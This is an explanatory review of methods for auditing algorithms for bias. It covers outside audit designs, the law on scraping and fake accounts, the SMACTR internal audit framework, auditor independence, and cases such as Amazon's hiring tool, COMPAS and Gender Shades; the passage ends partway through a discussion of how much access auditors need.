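# Auditing algorithms for bias: methods, frameworks and limits

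## What is an algorithm audit, and how can outsiders test for discrimination?

An algorithm audit evaluates an automated system against stated criteria and reports the findings to the company, the public, a regulator or a court. The system might rank job applicants, set prices, choose which advertisements a person sees or order the posts in a feed. A common criterion is whether the system treats groups of people differently or gives them different outcomes. Academic usage is often narrower. For example, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, included only empirical studies that looked for harmful behaviour in systems used in public or commercial settings.

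Audits for bias draw on two legal concepts. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes between groups, whatever the intent or cause. A hiring tool that subtracts points for women's names is an example of disparate treatment. A tool that favors unbroken employment, and so passes fewer women, may have a disparate impact even if it doesn't use gender.

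Audits also differ in who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. In a second-party audit, a contractor does so. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with, or obligation to, the organisation (the auditee). Third-party auditors usually cannot see the system's code or data, so they have had to find ways to test it from outside.

### The audit study

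Outside audits of algorithms are modeled mainly on the audit study, a field experiment that sends out matched testers or applications, differing in one trait, to detect discrimination. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the method in the 1970s to study racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*.

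In the best-known version, a researcher writes résumés showing equal education and experience, puts the name Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and sends them to real employers. The researcher chooses at random which name each employer receives, so other differences among employers even out across the two groups on average. If the résumés named Emily get more replies than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. Attributing the difference to race also requires assuming that employers read the name as a sign of race and not, say, of social class.

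Researchers can also send testers in person to rent a flat or buy a car, but two people never differ in only one respect. Both versions deceive their subjects and waste their time without their consent. Scholars have accepted this because the Belmont Report, the basic US statement of research ethics, allows researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and evidence of illegal discrimination is a large benefit. But this tolerance has limits. When a Columbia business professor sent restaurants made-up complaints of food poisoning in 2001 to study customer service, the owners of two dozen of them sued.

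### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their opening case is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States used it to book flights on most airlines. Staff at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and a group of them began choosing display criteria that favoured American's own flights, which they called "screen science". Agents and rival airlines eventually noticed that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required booking systems to disclose the criteria used to order flights, and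 the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, without singling out any of them. Platform audits focus on particular companies. An audit of search results is in practice an audit of Google, and Sandvig and colleagues expected companies singled out in this way to fight back. Their five audit designs place the researcher at different points between the platform and its users.

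In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. This can show what rules the program contains, but it gives the researcher no control over how the platform runs it. Platforms guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reddit had opened most of its code but kept part of its voting code secret for that reason. A trusted expert could hold the code in escrow, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading it would reveal much about discrimination. No real system contains a line that rejects applicants who are not white. When a program has many variables, nobody can predict its output without feeding in particular data, so the discrimination may lie in the combination of code and data. Expert programmers had also disagreed publicly about what one published piece of Reddit's ranking code did.

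In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what they saw on a platform, or collect their search records, without interfering with the platform. The researchers control only the choice of participants and questions. The audit can show that one group gets worse results, but the groups may differ in many other ways, so the cause stays uncertain. The sample must include enough people from every relevant group. Participants may also misremember, and survey research on other subjects has found error rates as high as 50% when people report their own behaviour. Software that records the screen would help, but fewer people will share their health or financial searches.

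In a scraping audit, the researcher writes a program that repeatedly queries the platform and stores the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used the technique to count 76,897 film genres on Netflix. The researcher controls the queries and can describe the results, but causal claims remain weak because user traits are not randomly assigned. The main obstacle in 2014 was legal. Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid automated downloading, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute, punishes unauthorised access to a computer. One of the four researchers had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

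The sock puppet audit comes closest to the résumé experiment. The researcher creates fake accounts or scripted users, decides what traits they signal and how they behave, and compares what the platform shows them. Random assignment supports a causal conclusion, even for traits that people hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. But the researcher automates access to the platform and also feeds it false information. The company may call that harmful, and enough fake accounts could change how the tested algorithm behaves. Sandvig and colleagues thought the legal risk would make this design unworkable in many important cases.

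Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, which replaces the scripts with people. A researcher might pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run specified searches from different countries and save the results. Because the researcher controls the task, conditions can be compared much as with sock puppets, although testers who use their own accounts bring their own histories with them. Paying testers is expensive, and those who pretend to be someone else still put false data into the system, though some versions needed no deception. Sandvig and colleagues favored the design because a real person using an ordinary account was unlikely to break the CFAA, and a crowd could run enough tests to find a pattern. Their argument is at least as much legal as scientific, and they themselves found it absurd that the same act might be legal for a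 person and illegal for a program.

They therefore closed by calling for "regulation toward auditability". They wanted the CFAA to exempt audits in the public interest, and research guidelines that weigh a company's terms of service against the value of a study instead of treating the terms as binding. They also proposed a standing, funded "algorithm observatory". They argued that the law treated deception in computer-based audits more harshly than the lies testers freely told landlords in the 1970s, even though such deception would place almost no burden on a large platform.

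### What a sock puppet audit can prove

In a hypothetical audit using the strongest of these designs, a researcher sets up 2,000 sock puppets with the same age, location and browsing history, then randomly assigns 1,000 to signal that they are male and 1,000 to signal that they are female. The platform shows an advert for a high-paid job to 18% of the male group and 12% of the female group.

The gap is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the wobble that chance would produce, is the square root of (0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The gap is nearly four times that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points. Chance is a poor explanation. Since the groups differed only in the gender signal, the signal changed the result. (The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent of one another, which a shared internet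 address could spoil.)

The mechanism remains unknown because any of three explanations would produce the same 6-point gap. The advertiser may have targeted men, the platform's model may have predicted that men would click more often, or rival advertisers may have outbid this one for women's attention.

The figure also does not describe what real men and women see, because their browsing histories differ and the puppets' do not. The test can therefore overstate or understate the real gap. For example, if the platform ignored stated gender and relied on browsing history, the puppets would show no gap even though real women still missed the advert. This kind of test is good evidence of how a platform treats a signal such as stated gender, but measuring disparate impact requires data on actual users.

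### The 2014 judgements after twelve years

Researchers have only partly followed the advice. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2025), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 87 used scraping without simulating users, and another 48 scraped while modelling particular users, the approach usually associated with sock puppets. Crowdsourcing was used in 32, and only one audit examined code, which came from open-source news apps. Sandvig and colleagues were right that code would be hard to get, but too pessimistic about scripts and fake accounts. Researchers borrowed the audit method to study discrimination, but since 2018 more than two-thirds of each year's audits have concerned distortion, such as skewed or unreliable information.

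Code audits have since had a better test, using the code behind the social network X's "For You" feed. X published much of this code in 2023 and updated it in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the updated version, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components that produced it, ignoring code that the current feed never reaches. They graded the rest on a four-step scale from fully inspectable to opaque, and found 13 points where working code depended on something missing from the release. The missing parts included the models that score posts and the real values of the 30 weights that turn predicted likes, replies and other reactions into a ranking. The public code sets all 30 weights to zero.

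One part of the audit shows both the uses and the limits of reading code. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code, where the checkmark is one input to the ranking model, with a weight that outsiders cannot see. Bekavac and Mayer therefore know where to look for favouritism towards paying users but cannot say whether it exists. Their findings also concern the published code, which may not match what X runs. The old doubt about code audits still holds, although missing models and settings limited this audit more than unreadable code did. The design looks more useful than it did in 2014 as a source of precise questions for a regulator or a data request.

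The sock puppet design has worked better than predicted, though on a small scale. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested whether TikTok targets advertising at minors, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids when the targeting relies on profiling. They paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21, giving both accounts in each pair the same gender, German location and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). They dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. The only sign of an account's age was the date of birth given at registration. Over ten days in December 2025, the six accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which an AI model classed 1,346 as advertising. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model's label about nine times in ten.

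The "profiling effect" was the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. Adverts bought through TikTok's own system showed an effect of 10 to 16 percentage points for adults and no consistent effect for minors. The effect for minors was 84 to 93 percentage points for promotional videos by creators and brands, which were mostly unlabelled. The DSA's definition of advertising excludes these videos because nobody pays the platform to promote them.

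The evidence for the second result is much stronger than for the first. The three minors' accounts saw only 28 formal adverts between them, too few to establish that TikTok complies with the ban. The adults' accounts also showed effects of 60 to 87 points for creators' promotions, so the feed seems to match these videos to users' interests whatever their age. Six new accounts with one interest each are also weak evidence about teenagers in general. Solarova and colleagues say the study was small because realistic accounts are costly to run, need constant monitoring and might be banned by the platform.

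In the third audit, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions on a person's behalf. A model wrote 20 personas for each race, gender identity or political group, and each persona chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The audit covered 804 combinations of an activity with one of those three traits and found 506 significant differences. In one, 25% of "very conservative" personas filled in the census online, compared with all personas in the other political groups.

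The total does not measure how common such bias is, because when a scenario showed no gap, the researchers had the model rewrite it up to three times, and they did not correct their significance tests for the extra attempts. The personas also differed in name, background and personality, unlike the sock puppets in the invented example, which varied in only one respect. Stereotypes could enter both when the model wrote a persona and when the persona made a choice.

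Five hundred paid American adults then made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, picking the one that more deserved a review for bias. On repeated pairs they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely above chance. Some accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. In one case, female personas set off an outdoor siren at a stranger's approach more often than male personas did. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic. Because the participants ranked results rather than running tests, the study cannot show whether human testers are better than scripts, but it is evidence against relying on a crowd to decide which disparities matter.

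### The law on scraping, fake accounts and data access

Christian Sandvig, the lead author of the 2014 paper, and other plaintiffs sued the US government in 2016 to challenge this legal obstacle, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the researchers planned to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination by giving them false information, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. The judge ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* page, the plaintiffs appealed because the ruling was one judge's opinion and no order prevented a prosecution. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United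 States* in June 2021 that the CFAA does not cover someone who has authorised access to a computer and then uses it improperly.

In *Van Buren*, the Court compared access to a gate, but the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes lingering doubt about whether a cease-and-desist letter or a website's terms can close it. For public pages, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that the CFAA likely does not bar scraping, even against the owner's wishes, as Crocker (2022) reported in *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

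The same court ruled on AI agents in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's Comet browser. It held that the person who directs the agent, not the company that makes it, "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) explains. The court limited its holding to the facts of the case. The reasoning could help researchers who give volunteers a tool for recording what a platform shows them. It is less helpful to researchers who run sock puppets, because they direct those accounts themselves.

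Criminal prosecution under the CFAA is thus a much smaller threat to an American auditor than it was in 2014. Civil suits remain possible. The *Sandvig* opinion, as quoted by the consultancy DisputeSoft, mentions lawsuits by website owners to enforce their terms of service. X has brought contract claims against two nonprofits over scraping tweets for research on hate speech. Ninth Circuit judges sounded sceptical of those claims at a hearing in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

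European law goes further. Article 40(4) of the DSA gives vetted researchers a right to obtain non-public data from very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to fundamental rights. The article does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. Article 40(3) already lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

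The legal basis for using fake accounts is less certain. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that their bots may have broken TikTok's terms of service. They rely on Article 40(12) of the DSA, which by their own interpretation permits such a breach when the research concerns systemic risks. The right of access also applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it does not cover the software that an ordinary employer uses to sort job applications.

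## How does a company audit its own system before launch?

When a company makes software for sorting job applicants, its staff can read the code, inspect the training data and question the engineers before the software has rejected anyone. They need no legal right of access to do this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for such first-party audits.

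The gap in the title arises because outside investigators usually examine a system after its release and see only its outputs. By then the system may have done harm, and even its developers may be unable to trace a fault to its source. In the hypothetical advert audit, outsiders could measure the disparity but not explain it, whereas an employee could look for the cause in the auction records.

Raji and colleagues borrowed from industries with longer experience of controlling risk. They took failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace, where engineers list the ways a design could fail, work out the consequences of each failure and rank them so that they can deal with the worst first. They also adopted the design history file, which medical device makers keep as a running record of how they developed a product. They based the auditor's role on internal auditors in finance, who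 typically have unrestricted access to people and records across the company.

These methods suit projects with written requirements and a record of each step. AI teams tend to work in fast cycles and may never write down what a model is supposed to do, so auditors may have to help engineers create the missing documents.

### The five stages of SMACTR

The SMACTR procedure is named after its stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths. Another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

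Scoping establishes what the system is for and which principles it should meet. The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of those principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes who the system might harm and how badly. Because developers may overlook their own assumptions, the review should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. At this stage, the photo booth's risks seem to be little more than inconvenience and some disappointed or excluded customers.

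In Mapping, the auditors chart the people involved in building the system, review the engineers' existing design records and interview staff, partly because decisions that each make sense locally can combine into a bad product. They also begin the FMEA. For the photo booth, it shows that the detector may fail people whose expressions differ from the expected smile, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with other customs for photographs.

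During Artifact Collection, the auditors gather the documents that the engineers should have produced and tick them off on a checklist. If any are missing, the auditors can sometimes write them or require the team to do so. The two most important kinds of document are model cards and datasheets. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes how a model was built, its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 and based on the sheets that accompany electronic components, describes how a dataset was collected and whether it concerns people.

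The photo booth's model card warns against taking a smile as proof of happiness. Its datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 face images, of which 58.1% show women and 77.8% show people aged 45 or under. Raji and colleagues reverse the skin-tone figures from their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), which lists 85.8% of the faces as lighter-skinned and 14.2% as darker-skinned. One proposed remedy is to add photos of under-represented groups, so a team that relied on the reversed figures would add light-skinned faces to a dataset that is already mostly light-skinned.

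The auditors do most of their own experiments in the Testing stage. They feed the system inputs designed to provoke the failures listed in the FMEA, which is called adversarial testing. They then enter the results in an ethical risk analysis chart. The photo booth's detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which conflicts with the fairness principle. It also raises a privacy risk because it handles images of faces, which are biometric data.

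The chart rates each failure high, mid or low by combining its likelihood and severity. The auditors estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in adversarial testing, and take severity from earlier work such as the social impact assessment and the interviews. Failures that are both likely and dangerous come first. Raji and colleagues give no formula, so the auditors must decide how to rank a rare but deadly failure against a common nuisance. The likelihood estimate also needs care, because a detector that fails on 30 of 100 faces that testers chose for their difficulty will not necessarily fail on 30% of customers.

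In the Reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles set out in Scoping and update the risk analysis. The auditors and engineers then write a plan to reduce the risks. An algorithmic design history file contains the documents from every stage, so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors condense this file into a summary report.

For the photo booth, the plan could be to retrain the model on more varied faces and to treat a smile as a pose instead of a sign of feeling. The automatic trigger would stay off until the customer gave permission on the screen, and a notice would explain how the booth stored face data. Company X could then approve the product. The permission step and the notice are changes to the booth rather than the model, so testing only the model's accuracy would not have suggested them.

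The child-abuse tool is a harder case. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the model on varied profiles to check whether it has learned associations with race or social class. But they cannot use accuracy figures to decide which kind of error to avoid, because that choice depends on values. Company X may stall or cancel the project because it is unsure whether such a tool should be used at all, or whether the team can make it safe enough.

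An internal audit could therefore stop a harmful product before any outsider knew it existed. But Company X and its clients are invented, so the examples illustrate the procedure and are not evidence that a real company would give up a paying project because of an audit.

### What the framework leaves to the company

SMACTR auditors judge a system against the company's own principles. Company X chose five common ones, but a company that adopted only safety and privacy could complete every stage of the audit without having to justify a racial disparity.

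The framework also sets no limit on acceptable disparity. Suppose the retrained detector recognises 98% of smiles on lighter-skinned faces and 93% on darker-skinned ones. The auditors would record the gap, but SMACTR has no rule for deciding whether the booth may launch. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards.

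In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for hospitals. They value FMEA as a way to start and guide critical thinking, not as a test of whether a system is acceptable, and warn that such analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

SMACTR also doesn't tell a company which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues call that choice equally important but don't cover it, so a company could audit its photo booth thoroughly and never audit its child-abuse screening tool.

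The hardest problem to fix is that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that audits can become a way to manage a company's reputation. They advise auditors to keep their own and their organisation's biases in mind, but that is a weak safeguard when the employer can overrule or dismiss them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside assessment of leading AI developers, partly as a guard against groupthink.

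Raji and colleagues treat internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks, as industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals do, and not as a substitute for outside audits. Internal audits also leave records that outsiders can use. Bekavac and Mayer compare the dead ends in their audit of X's code to carrying out the Mapping and Artifact Collection stages without access to the engineers or undisclosed settings. A good design history file could have answered many of their questions. But none of the five stages requires a company to publish its file, so outsiders benefit only if the company chooses to share it or the law compels it to.

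### Evidence of use since 2020

Little published evidence shows how companies use the full procedure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) found no earlier study of what machine-learning practitioners thought of FMEA as a way to manage social and ethical risks.

Evidence on the supporting documents is mixed. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of auditors' access to data, cites research showing low adoption of model cards, even though other researchers often refer to them. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, especially when working on several projects at once. Leading AI developers do publish system cards, which describe a system's behaviour and risks and, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, often include findings from third parties.

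In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) used a modified version of SMACTR to audit a model they had built to detect hip fractures on X-rays. The model outperformed five radiologists on 400 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of which showed fractures. The researchers then looked for the cases where the model failed.

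A radiologist reviewed every error and noticed that many involved abnormal bones. The model was wrong on half of the six X-rays showing Paget's disease or severe deformity, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. It also missed a badly displaced fracture, which people find simple to identify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that six images are far too few for a reliable error rate, and say the purpose was to discover possible failures that later trials can investigate.

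A separate test on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital exposed a larger problem. With the cut-off score chosen in Adelaide, the model caught only 75.0% of fractures, down from 95.5% on the Adelaide set, even though it still scored fractured hips higher than healthy ones almost every time. The researchers judged that the model would be unusable there unless someone reset the cut-off.

The model performed about equally well for men and women. But the researchers had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so even with full access to the model they could not compare its performance across those groups, which is a serious gap in a bias audit. The study is also only modest evidence about companies, because most of the researchers worked at universities, and a business may be less willing to publish faults in a product it hopes to sell.

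### Internal teams at Google and Twitter

Gebru and Mitchell, who helped write the SMACTR paper, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru called this a firing, while Google said it had accepted a resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after Mitchell had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. The company said Mitchell had broken its conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Although the dispute with Gebru was about research rather than a product audit, it shows how vulnerable critics are when they work for the company they criticise.

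In a report on responsible AI, Google (2025) describes an internal governance process that oversees AI throughout development, guided by the company's own AI principles and drawing on some outside expertise.

Twitter's experience shows what an internal team can do and how easily a company can remove it. In autumn 2020, users complained that the site's automatic image cropping favoured light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its tests had found no racial or gender bias, but admitted that it should have anticipated the risk when designing the product. The tests had used 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups. If the system preferred one group 54% of the time, a test of that size would miss the preference about four times in five at the usual 5% significance level.

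Twitter's staff then carried out a larger analysis. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) reported systematic disparities, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) linked to the technical details so that readers could reproduce the work. Twitter published these findings only after outsiders had complained.

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, worked on problems of this kind. In November 2022, within about a week of Elon Musk's takeover, Twitter cut the team in mass layoffs. Gizmodo reported that former staff had said publicly that the whole team was gone. Musk said that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day and had no choice but to cut jobs. Chowdhury told *Wired* that people had mistaken the scientific work of ethics teams for a political agenda (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center,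 2023). Before the layoffs, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* had noted that Twitter was not obliged to do this research, and that an executive or board member could easily make a case against it.

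## How does an auditor's relation to the company limit the audit?

Twitter could dissolve its ethics team because it employed the team's members. Auditors outside the company don't face that risk, but a contractor may depend on the company for future work, and someone with no contract may never see the system. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, examined how auditors work in each of these positions. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits or related work, received 152 survey responses and held 10 interviews.

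The survey is only a rough guide. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, including 12 as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and respondents could choose more than one role. Ninety respondents were in the US and 34 in the UK or EU, with almost none elsewhere.

In the survey, no first-party auditors (company staff) said they lacked access to a system's data or technical parts, compared with 58% of second-party auditors (contractors) and 50% of third-party auditors (outsiders). The survey included at most 16 contractors, so 58% must be 7 of the 12 who answered the question. If one of them had answered differently, the gap between contractors and outsiders would disappear, though both would still differ greatly from company staff. Contractors may still lack good access because the company decides what their contracts cover.

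Auditors also had little power to make companies act. Of 43 who answered, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) could not require changes before launch. About 80% had at least once recommended changes that the company did not make, but this figure does not measure how often companies ignore advice.

Many companies never undergo an audit. Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, said some legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

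### Company staff and Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the best-known case of a company finding bias in its own system. Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) drew on interviews with five people familiar with the work. From 2014, a team trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

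Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Costanza-Chock and colleagues present this as a company dropping a tool after an internal review found discrimination, but Dastin's sources gave a second reason, which was that poor data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. The case therefore does not show that Amazon would have given up a tool that was biased but otherwise worked.

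Amazon's recruiting tool shows that a company's staff can learn a lot about a problem that the public may hear little about. Outsiders could not have tested the tool because it was private, and they did not know about the problem until Reuters reported it in October 2018. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

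Even with full access, staff auditors have to choose which part of the company to work in. One internal audit lead told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that risk and compliance was the safest place for such a team but also the worst, because the people who build models hate dealing with that department.

### Contractors at pymetrics and HireVue

HireVue and pymetrics, which sell software for screening job candidates, each paid for an outside audit. Brookings, a US think tank, compared the results in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021).

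The pymetrics audit was much more thorough. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues tested the company's claim that it checks every model against the four-fifths rule and retrains those that fail. This US rule of thumb treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so a model that recommends 50% of men and 41% of women passes with a ratio of 0.82.

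The auditors, from Northeastern University, had pymetrics's documents, data and source code. They examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients, and created artificial data to try to make the code fail. They did not tell the company beforehand what they would examine. The company paid them through a grant before it saw the results, and they kept the right to publish. They concluded that the process met the legal standard, but did not release bias figures for the finished models.

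HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which read the documentation for one assessment and talked to HireVue's staff and outside stakeholders. ORCAA did not analyse the company's data or test its models. ORCAA noted in its report that the assessment was not representative of HireVue's other models and was not of the type most likely to be biased. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required readers of the report to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

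The better audit also caused a dispute. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, which has four authors from Northeastern and four from pymetrics, including the company's chief executive, Frida Polli. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", members of the research community objected in an open letter. The company had paid for the audit, which made it a second-party audit by the usual definition. The objection does not show that the findings were wrong. The choice of what to test is a more substantial limit. The auditors tested the company's own claim that its models satisfy the four-fifths rule, but a model can satisfy that rule and still be bad at predicting who will do a job well.

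Brookings points out that academics with other sources of income did the stronger audit, while a firm that depends on its clients' fees did the weaker one. Two cases cannot settle whether money made the difference, since pymetrics may have been more willing to open its files. But Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients "simply won't hire" an auditor who demands disclosure. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and only four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing their work.

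### Outsiders, COMPAS and Gender Shades

Third-party auditors can choose their own criteria and publish what they like. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica compared scores from a Florida county with defendants' later records. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

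Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It said that among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, similar proportions of Black and white people went on to reoffend, so a given score meant the same thing for both groups.

Both results can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in A and 30 in B later reoffend. A tool labels 50 people in A and 20 in B as high risk, and 60% of those labels are correct in each group. In A, the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. In B, it wrongly labels 8 of 70, or 11%. The tool therefore shows no disparity by Northpointe's measure but a large one by ProPublica's.

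An auditor working for Northpointe might have reported only the company's measure. ProPublica also released its data and code, so other researchers could examine both arguments. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that it is useful to give the audited company everything, because no one has a stronger reason than the company to look for mistakes.

The Gender Shades audit is better evidence of whether outsiders can bring about change. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance gender and skin tone. The companies sold the software to developers, so the auditors could test it as ordinary customers. They sent the companies their paper in December 2017 with the company names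 removed, then named all three publicly in February 2018.

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
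|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. These improved most for darker-skinned women, though every product still worked worst for them. The comparison with the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, is weaker evidence because nobody had run this test on their products in 2017, so they may have improved too.

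The improvement was also narrow. A later US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Those algorithms match two photographs of a person, which is a different task from classifying gender.

A system's measured error rate can depend on who tests it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on the new version of its software, while the re-audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which the software was at least 99% confident.

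Outsiders cannot choose the remedy either. Audits produce information for others to act on, as Diakopoulos (2026) puts it in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and a company that acts may create a new problem. IBM responded to the audit partly by building the Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use.

### How much access does a bias audit need?

Gender Shades needed only black-box access, meaning the auditors could submit inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. A system's outputs are direct evidence about that system, and the same test still works after the company changes its model. But such a test cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

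Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from seeing more. They trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions, some with an incentive to treat two groups alike and others with an incentive to treat them differently. A separate neural network served as the auditor and estimated each model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for the two groups. They varied the auditor's size, the number of queries it could make (from 4 to 100), and how much of the model it could access, from final answers alone to every internal layer.

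More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the auditor's network was large enough to use them. A larger network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing further into the model reduced it by only 1 to 3.

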